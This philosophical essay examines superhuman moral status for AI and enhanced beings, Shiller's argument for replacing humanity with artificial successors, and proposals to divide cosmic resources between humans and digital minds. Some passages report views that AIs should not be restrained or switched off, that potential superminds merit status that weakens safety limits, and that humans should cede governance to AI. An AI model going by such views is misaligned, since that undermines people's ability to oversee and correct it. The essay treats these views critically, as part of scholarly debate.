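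I think the complaint gives us reason to be suspicious of the threshold but doesn't show that it's wrong. A line can benefit those who drew it and still mark a real difference. The other species would also benefit from its own line, so self-interest counts against both. It would help to know what the second line marks, other than more of what we already have. Buchanan concedes that our failure to imagine a higher status doesn't make the idea incoherent, but he finds it unconvincing until someone explains this.

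### Agar's argument that post-persons are possible

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, tries to answer Buchanan without providing the account. He borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds for moral status. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but large ones might. Agar compares this to a Spanish school that places students in introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students can differ a good deal and both belong in the intermediate class, even though there is an advanced class above it. All known humans might similarly fall within one wide band. Human equality is therefore evidence that there is some threshold, but not that it is strong rather than weak.

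Buchanan also thinks persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the general good, so it's unclear what more a post-person could have. Agar uses Jeff McMahan's answer that inviolability has degrees. Most people accept that in an extreme emergency it could be right to sacrifice a few power plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 10,000 others, but not to save 9,000. A being that nobody may kill to save fewer than a million people would then be more inviolable than we are. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person will deny that saving any number of others could justify it. For everyone else, McMahan shows what a higher status could consist in, but not that any capacity would give a being that status.

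Agar argues that we should expect to be unable to describe this capacity. If post-persons owe their status to a form of practical reasoning that we lack, then properly understanding that reasoning would require being able to do it, at least clumsily, so anyone who could describe the capacity would already have it. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, where understanding the proof means being able to reproduce its main steps, not just repeat that arithmetic is incomplete.

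But we can often say what an ability is without having it. Someone who is tone-deaf can learn what perfect pitch is and test other people for it. Even if Agar is right, we would also be unable to describe a higher status if there were none, as he accepts, so he needs some positive evidence that there is one.

Agar argues by induction for a fourth level of moral status, above persons. He counts three levels so far: rocks, which have none, sentient animals such as sheep and toads, and persons. He holds that practical reasoning, like mathematics and unlike knowledge of English, has no upper limit, and he thinks it unlikely that three levels would fall within the range of minds we know and none in the endless range above. Smarter beings would probably recognise a fourth level, he argues, and we should defer to them if they are sincere, much as he accepts mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals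 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

Agar compares his argument to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and considers his own stronger because it generalises from three cases rather than one. I don't find it very persuasive. Each step up his list adds something new, first feeling and then accountability. Large improvements within a level don't seem to create another one, since he puts sheep and toads on the same level even though sheep are much more capable. So the list gives some reason to expect a fourth level if a third new thing appears, but little reason to expect one from better reasoning alone.

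The appeal to deference has a similar gap. A mathematician can usually lead a doubtful student through the proof, while post-persons would be asking us to accept a lower status for reasons we couldn't follow. They would also gain if we agreed. People with more education and power have often sincerely but wrongly believed that they mattered more than others.

### Would it be wrong to create them?

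Agar concludes that we shouldn't create post-persons because he worries that their existence would change what ordinary people deserve. He assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve, so his objection doesn't depend on their being cruel.

People now accept few reasons for sacrificing a person. It may be permissible in what Agar, following McMahan, calls a "supreme emergency", when many lives are at stake, but not merely to bring about a great benefit. So doctors can't kill one patient in an experiment that would cure a disease. But researchers carry out painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for people, and many consider this acceptable. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities", and he expects post-persons to find many of them. As their closest relatives, we might be the best subjects for research into their diseases. They might also find uses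 for human brains and bodies that we can't think of, just as we have found uses for things that apes ignore.

Post-persons would be beings with a higher moral status than people. Whether they could permissibly experiment on us depends on why it is wrong to experiment on people now. If it is wrong because people can reason about what to do, we would keep our protection, since we would still have that ability. If it is wrong because no existing being has a higher status than people, that reason would no longer hold once post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation because higher beings seem generally entitled to use lower ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

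Those examples don't favour the second explanation, because carrots and monkeys also lack the kind of practical reason that supposedly protects us, so both explanations predict that we may use them. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a case in which a higher being was entitled to sacrifice a being with that kind of reason, and we know of no such case. The second explanation also has the strange implication that if post-persons already live in another galaxy, we either lost our protection before we knew about them or will lose it when they visit, although nothing about us will have changed. Anyone who opposes experiments on monkeys will reject the induction from these examples anyway.

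Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them would be wrong. The harm to us might be acceptable if it were either compensated or outweighed. Compensation would require post-persons to benefit the same people they put at risk. Suppose an ordinary person has a 1% chance of dying each year. If post-persons' medicine halves that risk, and each person then has a 0.1% chance per year of being sacrificed, the total falls to 0.6% and everyone is safer than before.

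Agar expects post-persons to give us little compensation. A monkey used in research on Parkinson's disease doesn't get a place on the waiting list for the treatment it helped to develop, and he thinks post-persons would similarly meet all their own needs before ours. But unlike the monkeys, we could bargain. If post-persons begin as human volunteers, we could make them promise, before they are enhanced, to share what they discover. If they would treat us as we deserve, as Agar assumes, they should keep that promise.

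The harm to us could also be outweighed by the good of the post-persons' own lives. Agar replies that we have no obligation to create post-persons, and that we can avoid creating their needs by not creating them. Someone with a person-affecting view will agree, while a total utilitarian won't, particularly if a post-person's welfare counts for several times as much as ours. But Agar's paper is mainly about enhancing people, who usually exist already. If a living woman could become a post-person and would be far better off, forbidding the change deprives her of that benefit. Agar's reply applies much better to newly built minds than to her, unless the change is so radical that she wouldn't survive it.

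We could lose more than our protection against being killed. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas notes that adults exclude children from voting and run political institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings who could coordinate in much more sophisticated ways might claim the same right to exclude us. They wouldn't need a higher moral status, only abilities that made our participation a hindrance. Similarly, a being with the same status as ours but much stronger interests could have a better claim to a hospital bed. We could therefore suffer these losses even if no being can have a higher status than a person.

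*Weak transhumanism* cites a 2020 argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status rather than raise it. Whether an enhancement raises or lowers someone's status depends on which capacities matter for moral status.

### Higher in what respect?

Humans have been able to avoid this question because we seem to surpass other animals in every respect that philosophers consider important. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) groups these into three: how richly a being can enjoy and suffer, how well it can reason, and how far it can flourish through things like friendship, art and meaningful work. An artificial mind could far surpass us in one of these while falling far short of us in another.

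Schwitzgebel imagines two extreme cases. One is a being with vast achievements of conscious reasoning but no positive or negative emotions, like the Vulcans about whom Chalmers and Smithies disagree. The other is a planet-sized machine that feels the equivalent of 10³⁰ human orgasms every second but has no higher thought. He observes that such entities would be our superiors on some theories, our equals on others, and not persons on still others.

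| What gives a being its status | The reasoner | The pleasure planet |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for pleasure and pain, by degree | None | Far above ours |
| Rationality, by degree | Far above ours | None |
| Rationality, with a final threshold at personhood | Equal to ours | Below ours |
| Any feeling at all, with equal status for all who feel | None | Equal to ours |

Two people can both believe in super-patients, beings with a higher moral status than persons, and still disagree completely about which beings qualify, if one bases moral status on feeling and the other on reason. Requiring both would deny high status to a being that has only one of them, even if it far exceeds us in something we value.

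The first row also risks counting the planet's capacity for pleasure twice, as with the Titan earlier. If that capacity and the planet's status are both 1,000 times ours, its best moment counts for a million of our best moments. The reasoner's case avoids this double counting because its rationality isn't already part of its pleasure or pain. But on a hedonistic theory the reasoner has no welfare, so a high status would multiply zero. It can benefit from a higher status only if something other than feeling is good or bad for it, such as success in its projects.

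Schwitzgebel also considers AI systems that match humans in every morally relevant respect and vastly exceed us in at least one. He asks, without answering, whether we should save them first in an emergency and give up equal representation in government, or treat them as our moral equals.

Even a small chance that an AI has a higher status than a person could change whom we should save. Schwitzgebel discusses a compromise that weights an AI's claims by the probability that it is a person. If that probability is 15%, we would save five humans over six robots, but a hundred robots over five humans. If we also give each robot a 1% chance of having 200 times a human's status, that chance alone adds 2 to its expected weight, compared with 1 for a human. Under the compromise, we should then save one robot over one human, even though the robot probably isn't conscious. Schwitzgebel finds the compromise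 unsatisfactory even without the possibility of higher status, because it wrongs the robots if they are persons and can sacrifice real people to machines if they aren't.

### Status from potential, and minds that split

An AI might have a claim to superhuman moral status before it has superhuman capacities. In their tentative propositions about digital minds (listed as forthcoming in 2025), Bostrom and Shulman start from Kagan's view that a baby has a higher status because of what it could become. They suggest that the potential to become a "supermind" could plausibly raise a being's status even more.

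Potential here depends on how close a system is to becoming a supermind, or how likely it is to become one. It isn't enough that advanced technology could turn something into a supermind, since that might be true of a large boulder. A program that would become superintelligent if it had vastly more computing power has less potential than one that only needs somebody to remove a safety limit. A finished superintelligence confined to a small virtual world has more than either.

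If a system's potential to become a supermind gave it moral status, safety restrictions would be harder to justify morally, because the systems that most need restraining would often have the greatest potential. But potential is a doubtful basis for status. A ten-year-old can't vote now, even though she will probably be able to one day. We may protect babies because of the adults they will become, but we could also protect them because of what they already feel and how much their families love them. On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything if a mindless program never becomes a supermind.

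An AI that could divide and merge at will poses another problem for people who hope that the threshold view will keep humans equal to any future AI. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe the view's ideal as "One cookie and one vote for each", and then imagine such an AI, a "fission-fusion monster" with human-level abilities. On 1 November it splits into a million individuals, who each apply for unemployment benefits and receive a cookie. The next day they all vote for the same candidate. On 3 November they merge back into one individual that has a million cookies and remembers casting every vote.

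None of the million has a higher status than a human, so the threshold view gives no reason to refuse any of them. We could instead treat them all as one person with a single share. But as Schwitzgebel points out, some of the copies might want to go on living separately. They would have to survive on a tiny fraction of a share or merge back into the others, and merging might be much like dying for them.

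## Derek Shiller's proposal to replace humanity with artificial beings

In his 2017 *Bioethics* paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Derek Shiller argued that if we can build artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should arrange for our species to die out and leave the planet's resources to them. Someone can accept this conclusion while thinking that no being has a higher moral status than a person, because the artificial beings might still have better lives.

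### The argument and the kind of extinction it recommends

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
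3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would greatly improve the well-being of future generations, we should make it, even if different beings will exist as a result.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would support better lives if artificial beings used them instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out without much loss to the people alive at the time.
6. So once such beings are possible, we should engineer our extinction to make room for them.

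Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. He calls the third the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller has in mind a slow, voluntary extinction. Nobody would have to die early or be forced to stay childless. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would dwindle to a single person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. He sees no reason why the last humans must be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial descendants.

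Shiller leaves open how strong the "should" is in his claim that we should replace humanity. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, so someone who has a human baby may do nothing wrong. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. In a footnote, he suggests it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because so many wild animals suffer.

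### What we owe to those who live later

Shiller derives the third premise from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't gain a little by making future generations far worse off. This principle is harder to explain than it looks, because large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. The people living on an Earth we had depleted would never have existed if we had conserved its resources, so as long as their lives were worth living, we wouldn't have made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

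Suppose we face the first pair of choices below, and our descendants face the second.

| Choice | Welfare of each present person | Welfare of each later being |
|---|---|---|
| Deplete resources | 55 | 40 |
| Conserve resources | 50 | 80 |
| Continue humanity | 50 | 80 |
| Replace humanity | 45 | 800 |

Most people think depletion is wrong, even though it doesn't lower any particular person's welfare, because different people would live on the conserved Earth. Shiller infers that we have a reason to prefer futures with more welfare to futures with less, and that this reason applies equally to the second pair. He adds that nearly every major policy does some harm in the long run, so we might have to reject policies that are good on the whole if future harms counted and future benefits didn't.

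We can accept the first verdict and reject the second by saying that we owe later people a decent life, not the best possible one. If a decent life is 60, depletion is wrong and continuing humanity is fine. This view seems closer to how most parents think about their children than the principle Shiller borrows from the ethicist Julian Savulescu, that parents choosing among possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. But it also implies, awkwardly, that people who could leave their descendants a world at 800 would do nothing wrong by running it down to 80 for a small gain.

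On a strict person-affecting view, replacing humanity leaves present people 5 worse off and benefits nobody, because the artificial beings would otherwise never exist to miss anything. The argument then fails at its third premise. But the case for conservation fails too, since depletion leaves present people 5 better off and harms nobody. Anyone who uses this reply against replacement therefore needs another reason to care about the climate three centuries from now. Shiller regards the claim that we owe future generations little as extreme and says few people hold it.

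A weaker version counts benefits to particular people as one consideration among several. Because total welfare also matters on this version, depletion can be wrong, but replacement can't be ruled out.

Even the strict view doesn't imply that a human future would be better than an artificial one. The philosopher Hong, who wants to defend humanity's survival, explains why. Suppose a world of humans is exactly as good as one in which a happy artificial being, Iris, takes the place of one human. Making Iris happier would improve the second world, since it would be better for her. The second world would then be better than the first, although it wouldn't be better for anyone than the first. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of the strict view must hold that the two worlds can't be compared at all. The view gives weight to the interest that people alive now have in humanity's survival, but it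 gives no reason to prefer either human or artificial successors once those people are gone.

That interest may be larger than the fifth premise allows. Many people want grandchildren, and many work on things they hope will matter to someone later. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher connects the meaning of our lives with a "collective afterlife", the continuation of human-like lives after we die. He thinks artificial offspring could help provide one. If so, they might make extinction easier to accept, but this is a reason to create them, not to stop having human children.

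### Whether the successors would feel anything

Replacing us with artificial beings would be pointless if they felt nothing, and the same is true of filling a galaxy with hedonium. Shiller says it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial beings have feelings, but he sketches a reply in a footnote. He argues that engineers are copying the functions of neurons with increasing success, so they will probably be able to build beings that act as we do. We already think that animals have feelings like ours when they behave like us as a result of similar processes, and he thinks we should say the same of machines.

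The comparison with animals is weaker if people designed or trained the machine to act like a human. Nobody designed a dog's yelp to resemble a human cry, so the resemblance is some evidence of a shared cause. A machine's cry might resemble ours only because its makers wanted it to.

Someone who maximises expected welfare might still accept the argument even if artificial beings probably feel nothing, for the same reason that Bostrom's AI might build its nine-neuron networks. But Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed also applies here, so the same person should be willing to wait for better research. A slow extinction would also leave time to notice a mistake and reverse it, as long as enough people remained.

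Shiller warns that sceptics who rely on doubts about artificial consciousness haven't addressed the moral question of whether artificial beings should replace humanity. If a better theory of consciousness removed those doubts, the sceptics would need another objection.

### Whether humans and artificial beings really compete

Some people think human imperfections make life better, because overcoming difficulties is worthwhile. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever difficulties improve a life, including mortality and unrequited love. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery, and that we don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

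Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, since our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans, he adds, would need food and space, and artificial beings might do far more with the same resources. Much of his argument depends on this second point, because if there were plenty of resources for everyone, we could create the artificial beings and still have children.

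Humans and artificial beings could compete for resources on Earth, where farms already cover much of the land and data centres need electricity that people also want. But Earth receives only a tiny part of the Sun's output. Eight billion people, at a little over 2,000 watts each, use about one part in 24 trillion of that output. A civilisation that could collect most of the Sun's energy would gain almost nothing, as a share of its total, by getting rid of us. If people or machines learned to collect that much within a few centuries, a gradual extinction that took a thousand years would finish long after it had stopped being useful.

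A total utilitarian wouldn't be satisfied with this. However small our share is, artificial beings might use it to produce 1,000 times as much welfare as we do, a gain worth 999 human civilisations. But this would just add slightly more artificial beings, without making the existing ones noticeably better off. So it matters whether "greatly improve the well-being of future generations" means making later lives better or increasing total well-being. Shiller deliberately doesn't say what grounds our duties to the future. With abundant resources, his argument works only if the phrase means increasing the total, an interpretation that many people who worry about the climate would not accept.

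Shiller considers the objection that humans should be preserved for the sake of diversity, as we preserve giant pandas. He answers that artificial beings could be much more varied than humans, who share one physiology and similar goals, and that humans have greatly damaged natural diversity. He adds that it might also be unfair to create people with worse lives just to add variety. But he allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. It is hard to see why the number must then be so small, unless resources are scarce.

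### Hong's group prioritarianism

Hong looked for a theory based only on welfare that still implies that replacing everyone would be bad. In his standard case, the resources that support one happy human could support ten artificial beings, each with 100 times as much welfare. The swap is an improvement according to total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism and ordinary prioritarianism. For example, if the value of a life is the square root of its welfare, a human with a welfare of 100 contributes 10, while ten artificial beings with 10,000 each contribute 1,000. Repeating the swap eventually replaces every human, and each step seems to be an improvement.

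Group prioritarianism applies the square root, or some other function with diminishing returns, to the total welfare of each *group*. The value of the world is the sum of the results. Extra welfare adds little value when it goes to a group that already has an enormous amount, so it can be better to help a group that has less. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and that one unit yields 1 unit of welfare if humans use it and 1,000 if artificial beings do.

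| Resources for humans | Total welfare | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | Minus infinity |
| 50 | 50,050 | 230.7 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 99,001 | 315.6 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 99,900.1 | 316.39 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 316.23 | Minus infinity |

With square roots, the best plan gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. Replacing them entirely is only about 0.05% worse, so a small extra benefit elsewhere could outweigh humanity's extinction. With logarithms, the best plan splits the resources equally, even if artificial beings are a million times as efficient as humans. No amount of welfare for artificial beings could make up for the loss of the human group. The theory's case against replacing humanity is therefore either weak or absolute depending on which function is used, and nobody knows how to choose the function.

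Hong supports the view with ordinary cases. A nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each, while a shopping mall built on their habitat would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would still save the bears. People may also think it better to offer a job to someone from a marginalised group when another applicant is equally qualified and equally well off. People usually explain such judgements by appealing to biodiversity or justice, but Hong explains them by saying that a group's welfare matters in its own right.

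The theory needs a way to decide what counts as a group. If everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes total utilitarianism, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If the theory uses logarithms, adding bees as a third group would entitle them to a third of everything. Hong suggests that groups matter when membership helps to explain large differences in welfare, and would settle the details by asking which redistributions seem right. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it weakens the argument against replacement, because someone who sees no reason to favour humans as a group could use the same method to conclude that humans don't count as one.

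Diminishing returns also make it better to split groups up. If a group's value is the square root of its welfare, a group with 1,000 units is worth 31.6. If its members oppressed the bald until there were two groups, one with 500 units and one with 490, their combined value would be 44.5. Hong avoids this result by holding that populations made up of different groups can't be compared. Creating a group by oppression is therefore neither better nor worse, and the same is true of adding artificial beings to a world of humans. For extinction to count as worse under this rule, humanity must remain a group after its last member dies. Otherwise the worlds with and without humans would contain different groups and couldn't be compared.

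The view also makes history relevant. If ancient Egyptians were extremely well off and their welfare counts towards their group's total, an Egyptian today has a slightly weaker claim to a chocolate bar. Hong accepts this because counting past welfare also explains why we might owe reparations to a group that is no longer worse off.

Hong takes more seriously another case, in which a few royals have splendid lives and a vast population has lives barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of the masses or add one royal with a mediocre life. If returns diminish steeply enough, the theory favours adding the royal, because the masses are so numerous that their group already has the larger total. But neither function in the table gives this result. If there are a billion people at 1 unit each and ten royals at 1,000 each, doubling the masses' welfare raises the value by about 13,000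 with square roots and 0.69 with logarithms. Adding a royal with a welfare of 10 raises it by 0.05 and 0.001 respectively. The objection applies only to functions whose returns diminish even more steeply, such as one on which a group's contribution levels off completely.

Hong is willing to accept some results like this, partly because humans are in the royals' position compared with insects. A theory that always put the masses first might require us to give our resources to insects, and one that always favoured the best-off group might require us to give them to artificial beings. Someone who didn't already want to save humanity might think Hong is choosing a theory because of the conclusion it supports.

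### Whether people may favour their own kind

Most people who object to replacement probably do so because they care about humanity, not because of how they think welfare adds up. Shiller compares such attachments to biases in favour of one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set them aside. Bernard Williams defended attachment to humanity in "The Human Prejudice". According to his own summary, reprinted in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), critics who call our concern for humans a prejudice are themselves trying to project human attitudes on to the universe. Williams thought it was enough that humans matter more to *us*, and that there is no neutral point of view from which we would have to defend this.

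Williams imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that our part of the universe would be better without us. He thought a human could properly respond by asking which side someone is on. The people in Shiller's proposal are in a similar position, except that they would have to create the beings that replace them.

The obvious objection is that a racist can say the same thing. Williams answered that racists usually try to justify their preference with false claims about the other group, whereas people who help a fellow human rarely think they need a further justification. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a racist could drop the false claims and simply say that white people matter more to him. According to the abstract of *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates the similarity to racism and ignores how arbitrary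 species membership is. He also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory on which people have reasons only when these connect with something they already care about. Diamond (2018) argues in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* that some of Williams's other critics, including Peter Singer, have misunderstood his essay.

The comparison with racism is strongest when someone uses partiality as a reason to deny help to minds that already exist, because racism also harms existing people. Declining to create artificial successors harms no existing being, and most of us think parents may have a child of their own even if a different child would be happier. So partiality could be wrong as a reason to ignore an artificial being in pain but acceptable as a reason to go on having human children.

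Partiality toward humans can justify rejecting replacement only if it is a permission to favor them or a loyalty to them. Giving human welfare extra weight isn't enough. If we counted it at ten times its value, artificial beings that got 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources would still add more to the total.

Partiality might not always favour biological humans. Williams says we should consider who might belong with "us". Artificial beings who grew up in human families, spoke our languages and remembered our history might belong. Shiller already calls them our children. People who came to see such beings as part of "us" might worry much less about replacing humans with them, while still resisting replacing humans with strangers.

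### Who has spoken for and against AI successors

In 2025 and 2026 some well-known people discussed AI successors in public, but their arguments were often about intelligence, power or evolution rather than welfare. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025 in which David A. Price interviewed Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award that March. Sutton had asked why AIs shouldn't be more powerful than people if they became smarter and so could be. He compared AIs to children, for whom no parent would want an off switch. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reported on the same essay, but its headline goes well beyond Sutton's answer, since someone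 can be untroubled by an outcome without hoping for it.

Supporters of a "Worthy Successor" do recommend this outcome. Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters* quotes one who says that creating such a being should ultimately be the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence, and who describes it as having "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive", among other things. In a January 2026 interview, Dan Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed the traits of a worthy successor and whether it matters if AI is sentient (NonZero Newsletter, 2026). Shiller considers sentience essential, because a successor that felt nothing would have no welfare. The ability to survive doesn't make something good either, since a virus that wiped out humanity would have survived better than humans did.

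*The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter about an invitation-only symposium on the idea, describes the further argument that AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to keep them down. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. According to the newsletter, this is not a fringe view, but attendance is weak evidence of agreement, and at least one speaker was opposed. The former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" (Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026).

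A contributor to the discussion *Alignment and succession* defends a version of the proposal that doesn't maximise anything. On this view, someone might want to replace every human with a copy of an AI model they admire, much as they might replace a poor forest with a better one. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views appeal to people because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and believing that our replacement is good, heroic or inevitable makes it less so. That may be true of some supporters, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

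Religious opponents object that these ideas rank some lives above others. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, listed as *Magnifica humanitas* in Revkin's *What to Think and Do*, appeared in May 2026. According to *ΑΙ* (2026), a column in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, the Pope's worry about transhumanism and posthumanism is that people who aim to perfect or surpass the human being will next accept that some lives are worth less and can be sacrificed. Shiller rules out coercion, so the worry is about what others might do with his conclusion.

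By late 2026 the heads of AI companies were mostly arguing about whether humans should hand over decisions to AI. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should cede authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in a post that we "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). None of them was defending or attacking human extinction, which is a separate question because people could lose control of the world and still live well in it.

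In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that humans would either merge with digital intelligence or be its "biological bootloader" and then fade away. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the merger, which Altman presented as a way for people to survive, would mean our extinction. Mills reports that in November 2026 Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control.

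Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, defends something close to Williams's partiality, which Ball calls "human chauvinism". According to the Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, he argued in an October lecture that because humans built civilisation, it should remain a "human conversation" even if AI systems join it. The reviewer complains that Ball never says what is valuable about humans, though Williams thought no such justification was needed.

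In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball worries that humans could be displaced without anyone choosing successors. If companies run by AI outcompete companies that keep people in charge, owners will have a strong incentive to hand over control, and the economy may come to serve machines more than people. This would not meet Shiller's conditions, because people wouldn't have agreed to it, they might lose a great deal, and competition would select for productive machines whether or not they could feel anything.

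## Proposals to divide resources between humans and more valuable minds

Shiller allowed that a token number of humans could live on in small communities after artificial beings had replaced the rest. Other writers would leave humans a planet, a galaxy or millions of galaxies, and give everything else to minds that can do more with it. They argue that both sides could get nearly all they want because the universe is so large.

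### Four ways to divide the universe

Bostrom made his 2014 proposal while discussing an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that AI would convert everything into hedonium, and humans would die. Bostrom preferred to set aside the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years, and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* quotes his claim that this is "consistent with placing great weight on morality", though not with always putting morality first.

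Pearce would start the utilitronium shockwave just outside the biosphere, or outside whatever civilisation our descendants have built by then. Everything within reach would become utilitronium except a "negligible island (or archipelago)" of minds living on gradients of bliss. He calls this compromise inelegant in theory but effective in practice.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies that divide resources by share rather than by location. Under policy A, humans get everything. Under policy B, everything goes to super-beneficiaries, which are digital minds that get far more welfare from resources than humans do. Under policy C, super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. They think we should try to make C more likely and A and B less likely.

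The most detailed proposal is Baum and Owe's *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute dated 26 September 2022. It suggests preserving Earth and its surroundings for the life already here, and rearranging the rest of the cosmos to contain as much moral value as possible. It leaves open where the boundary should be, what counts as value outside it, and what should happen inside it, so Bostrom's preserve is one version of the plan.

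Baum and Owe start from two conflicting intuitions. It seems good to make something better if we can, but it also seems a terrible loss, and an unfair demand, for everyone on Earth to die to make room for something superior. Dividing resources so that humans keep Earth is consistent with both intuitions, and it takes little from the optimisers because Earth is such a small part of the cosmos. Baum and Owe also consider letting humans and optimised beings live side by side. The new beings could help us with our problems or enjoy having us as pets, but Baum and Owe doubt that this would really preserve Earth.

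### What each side gives up

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, fewer than Bostrom assumed. On that estimate, policy C gives humans two million galaxies, while Bostrom's preserve gives them a single galaxy.

A total utilitarian values resources in proportion to their amount, so they would consider C 99.99% as good as B, or very slightly more counting the humans' welfare. Reserving only the Milky Way for humans would lose one part in 20 billion.

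Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may also be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Humans can give up 99.99% of all resources and lose so little only if each extra galaxy matters less to them than the last.

Suppose the value of resources to humans is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount of value. Humanity now uses about one part in 24 trillion of the Sun's output. If every galaxy has 100 billion stars like the Sun, going from our present resources to all the resources within reach takes nearly 35 tenfold increases. Policy C gives up four of those increases. Alternatively, the value to humans might level off, so that one star gets us halfway to the best possible human future and more stars bring us gradually closer to it. The table sets the value of having all the resources within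 reach at 100%.

| What humans get | Part of all resources | Value if logarithmic | Value if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 1 in 10,000 | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 70% | Over 99.99% |
| The Solar System | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ | 39% | 50% |

The 90% figure is about right for policy C if preferences are logarithmic, but not for a preserve the size of the Solar System. Small preserves suit people who gain little from resources beyond a modest amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or beyond it, with no war and almost no suffering. Someone who thinks the future could hardly be better than that needs only a tiny part of one galaxy.

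In their later propositions, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for humans, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. They suggest that everybody should at least get a fantastically good life, and perhaps also a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, which would be about two million stars each. For eight billion people, these shares add up to 0.0008% of the total, well below the human share in policy C. Their most generous suggestion is that humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. A total utilitarian would then lose a thousand times as much as under C.

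### If humans want as much as possible too

Some people might want as many flourishing human lives as possible. For them, as for the total utilitarian, the value of resources grows in proportion to the amount, so policy C is only 0.01% as good as policy A. No other division would satisfy both sides either, because each side can gain resources only at the other's expense.

A coin toss could decide whether humans or the more valuable minds get all resources. If both sides value resources in proportion to the amount, the toss gives each an expected 50% of the value of having everything. An equal split gives them the same value, with certainty. But if human preferences are logarithmic, giving humans 0.01% of resources and the other minds the rest achieves 88% of the maximum value for humans and 99.99% for utilitarians, so both sides should prefer it to the toss. This is why Shulman and Bostrom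 want to reach an agreement before anyone knows who will be in control.

People's preferences could also change as they get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that the very rich have already satisfied the wishes that are easy to satisfy. Their remaining wishes, even if purely selfish, may be satisfied only in proportion to the resources they have. People today might happily trade distant galaxies for a wonderful life on Earth, but once they have that life, they may want the galaxies too, which could make the same bargain much harder to reach.

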